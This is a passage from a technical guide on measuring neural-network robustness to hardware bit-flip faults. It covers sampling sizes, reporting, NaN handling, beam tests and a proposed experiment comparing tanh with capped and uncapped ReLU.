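|---|---|---|---|
| Six 32-bit biases | 192 | 171 | 189 |
| Digit network with 21,840 parameters | 698,880 | 1,534 | 9,474 |
| VGG16 | 4.4 billion | 1,537 | 9,604 |

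The margin of error applies to the whole group sampled, not to smaller groups within it. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues first injected 150 faults per layer across all 32 bits, then limited the main test to the top 12. This left about 129 flips per bit position in a layer, so the margin for a single position can reach 8.6 percentage points. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020) injected 100 random flips per layer, which gives a margin of up to 9.8 points.

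### Sampling rare disasters

A margin of error of 2.5 percentage points is little use when the failure rate is far below 2.5%. In Hong and colleagues' exhaustive test of the digit network, about 1 flip in 63 did serious damage with ReLU and about 1 in 1,400 with tanh. A random sample of 1,534 flips would therefore contain about 24 harmful ones with ReLU but only about one with tanh. The tanh sample would have a one in three chance of containing none, which would make the network look invulnerable.

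Sampling by bit position solves most of this problem, because nearly all the harmful flips are in the top exponent bit. The network has 21,840 such bits, and the formula gives a sample size of 1,436. About 33 of the sampled flips should be harmful with tanh and about 720 with ReLU, which is enough to estimate both rates. The failure rate for a random flip anywhere in the network is the average of the rates for the 32 bit positions.

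Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, also group numbers by value, because the same flip can be dangerous in one weight and harmless in another. For each layer and bit position, they make the number of injections in a group proportional to

W × √(r × (1 - r))

where W is the group's share of all values and r is a risk score between 0 and 1, based on how far the flip moves the number. They then multiply each group's measured failure rate by W and add up the results.

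Their method needed 34,934 injections for activations in a small image classifier, while an earlier method needed 740,354. When checked against a test of all 9.4 million possible faults, their method's average errors were well within the 1% margin. For weights in the same network, it needed about a ninth as many injections as the earlier method. It may be less efficient for tanh, because tanh limits the damage from a jump, which makes the jump's size a poor guide to that damage. The weighted average should still be correct as long as every group receives some injections.

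### Reporting more than the mean

The ReLU version of the road-scene network had a mean error rate of 4.21% but a standard deviation of 16.91%, because a few flips caused most of the errors. A histogram would show this. A paper without room for one can report the median, the worst 5% of trials, and the share of trials in which accuracy falls below a usable level, which are more informative than the mean alone.

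The number of trials limits what any of these measures can show. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh averaged 10 rounds of random flips, and Bacellar and colleagues ran about 100 trials at each fault rate. If 10% of trials end in a severe loss of accuracy, there is a 35% chance that 10 trials include none. With 100 trials, there is a similar chance of missing a severe loss that happens 1% of the time.

### Differences between the networks

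A comparison should report both the accuracy lost and the accuracy that remains, because a network with low **fault-free accuracy** can look robust when judged by its loss alone. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, tested a ResNet18 with ReLU and a version protected by Swap ReLU6, which is based on Cavagnero and colleagues' method. At the higher of two fault rates in the neuron outputs, the ReLU network fell from 88.14% to 73.99% and the protected one from 72.80% to 70.97%. The protected network lost far less accuracy but was still less accurate than the ReLU network.

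**Weight size** matters because the choice of activation function can affect how large the trained weights are. In a test that protected the top exponent bit, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh's weight scaling alone raised accuracy under faults by about 42 points on average. In fixed-point formats, a layer with a wider range of weights has larger steps, so every flip changes a weight by more. A comparison should include each network's weight distribution, especially the share of weights between 1 and 2 in magnitude.

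Researchers should compare the unpruned networks before pruning them. If they then prune each network until it has lost the same amount of accuracy, the networks may end up with different sizes, as the road-scene networks did. Pruning each layer by the same amount avoids this, but may reduce one network's accuracy more than another's.

It is also safest to keep the **width** of the network the same for every activation function, because studies disagree about its effect. Bacellar and colleagues found that wider networks failed at lower fault rates, while Hong and colleagues found that doubling the width left the share of vulnerable parameters unchanged. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite a comparison in which larger networks were more robust. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers count faults, since a fixed rate per bit gives a large network more flips.

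### NaN and infinity

How a study handles NaN trials can change the measured advantage of tanh or sigmoid severalfold. In the road-scene networks, flipping the top exponent bit gave a mean error rate of 35.5% with ReLU and 17.9% with sigmoid, a ratio of about two to one. If every NaN ruins the whole image, dropping the NaN trials would reduce the rates to about 30% and 4%, raising the ratio to more than seven to one.

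*MoRS* (2021), which models faults in low-voltage memory, changes NaN and infinite weights to one or zero before running the network. This makes sense if the real device would do the same, but otherwise it removes some of the worst faults from the test. Bacellar and colleagues leave NaN and infinity out of their formula for the error in floating-point weights, so it can't predict the damage these values cause.

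The best default is to count a NaN output as a wrong answer and also report how often NaN occurs. The program has to check for NaN, because software that picks the highest score may still return a class when the scores are NaN, and that class will sometimes be correct by chance. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* checked the output of every layer and found that the rates of NaN and infinity differed slightly between CPUs and GPUs and between batch sizes, so the processor type and batch size should also stay fixed.

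### Attacks and clustered faults

A search for the most damaging bits does not measure the effect of random faults. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an attack that made an 8-bit ResNet-18 malfunction by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. The lowest accuracy in a set of random trials tends to fall as the number of trials rises, so two networks can be compared on this measure only if they undergo the same number of trials.

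Real faults may also cluster. Suppose a fault flips the top exponent bits of 32 weights. If they all belong to one neuron, tanh limits the damage to one wrong output, but if they belong to 32 different neurons, all 32 outputs may saturate. Tests with independent flips mostly produce scattered damage, so a second test could corrupt whole rows or columns of weights, following the layout of the device's memory.

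### Software and beam tests

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues used TensorFI2, which injects faults into TensorFlow networks, and modified it to handle integer networks. PyTorchFI injects faults into PyTorch networks by changing weights or neuron outputs. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) describes an extension of PyTorchFI that can choose layers in proportion to their size, so a layer with six biases is chosen less often than one with thousands of weights.

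These programs ignore the details of the processor, but that does not always matter. *MRFI* (2023) compared its injection software with a detailed simulator of an accelerator running VGG-16, and both showed similar trends as the number of bit flips increased.

Esposito and colleagues found larger differences when they injected faults into the instructions of a graphics processor. The following table shows the accuracy of MobileNetV2 at similar bit error rates, with three ways of limiting activations:

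| | Flips in stored weights | Faults in arithmetic units |
|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 66.56% | 34.32% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 72.45% | 49.11% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 81.63% | 60.63% |
| Ranger | 69.37% | 68.47% |

Ranger was the least effective method against flips in weights and the most effective against faults in arithmetic units. The paper's text is inconsistent about which method worked best, so the measured accuracies are a better guide. Instruction-level faults also caused crashes, in up to 47.5% of cases for faults in MobileNetV2's registers, while flips in weights caused none.

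Radiation tests are more realistic still, because particles can strike parts of the processor where software can't inject faults. For *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) exposed graphics processors to neutron beams for the equivalent of more than 380,000 years of normal operation. They kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that two particles would rarely affect the same run. During matrix multiplication, one particle usually corrupted several outputs.

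They then tried to reproduce the damage in software, using the object detector YOLOv3. A mixture of single flips, random values, and faults affecting groups of 32 parallel calculations produced nearly the same share of serious errors as the beam tests. That share was 8.66 times as high as with single flips alone in 32-bit floating point, and 3.53 times as high in 16-bit. The software tests used images on which the beam had already caused serious errors, so the ratios may differ for ordinary images.

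This is strong evidence against using single flips to represent every fault in a processor. It is much weaker evidence about flips in stored weights, because the researchers chose to study errors in the processor and not in its main memory. A beam test also can't show where each error began, so it is useful for checking a simulation but poor for finding out why one activation function does better than another.

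### A design for tanh, ReLU and clipped ReLU

The small digit network with 21,840 parameters is a convenient place to start, because Hong and colleagues' exhaustive counts provide something to check against. It has no batch normalisation, so few flips should produce NaN. Four versions are enough:

| Version | How to make it |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Train from scratch |
| ReLU with an added cap | Copy the trained ReLU network and cap each layer at its largest output on the training images |
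| ReLU capped at 1 | Train from scratch |
| tanh | Train from scratch |

Five seeds give 20 networks. In each one, the 2.5% margin requires these flips of the top exponent bit:

| Layer | Parameters | Share of the network | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 260 | 1.2% | 223 |
| Second convolutional | 5,020 | 23.0% | 1,177 |
| First fully connected | 16,050 | 73.5% | 1,403 |
| Last fully connected | 510 | 2.3% | 384 |

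Another 1,534 flips, spread over the other 31 bits, bring the total to 4,721 per network and 94,420 for the whole experiment. The overall top-bit failure rate is the average of the four layers' rates, weighted by each layer's share of the network. The failure rate for a random flip is 1/32 of that average plus 31/32 of the rate for the other bits.

Comparing plain ReLU with capped ReLU isolates the effect of bounding the activation. The two versions of the network have the same weights and, without faults, should give the same answers on nearly every image. They can also receive exactly the same bit flips, so any difference must come from the cap.

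Comparing tanh with ReLU capped at 1 tests the effect of the function's shape, since neither function can exceed 1. Tanh has negative outputs and a smooth curve, while capped ReLU has neither, although training may also give the two networks different weights. A fifth version with HardTanh, which is limited to values between -1 and 1, would help separate the effect of negative outputs from that of the curve, because it has negative outputs but no curve.

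If the bound explains most of tanh's advantage, the added cap should bring ReLU close to tanh, and most of the remaining harmful flips should be in the last layer. Repeating the experiment with 8-bit weights is a further check, because it should shrink the gap between plain ReLU and the bounded versions.
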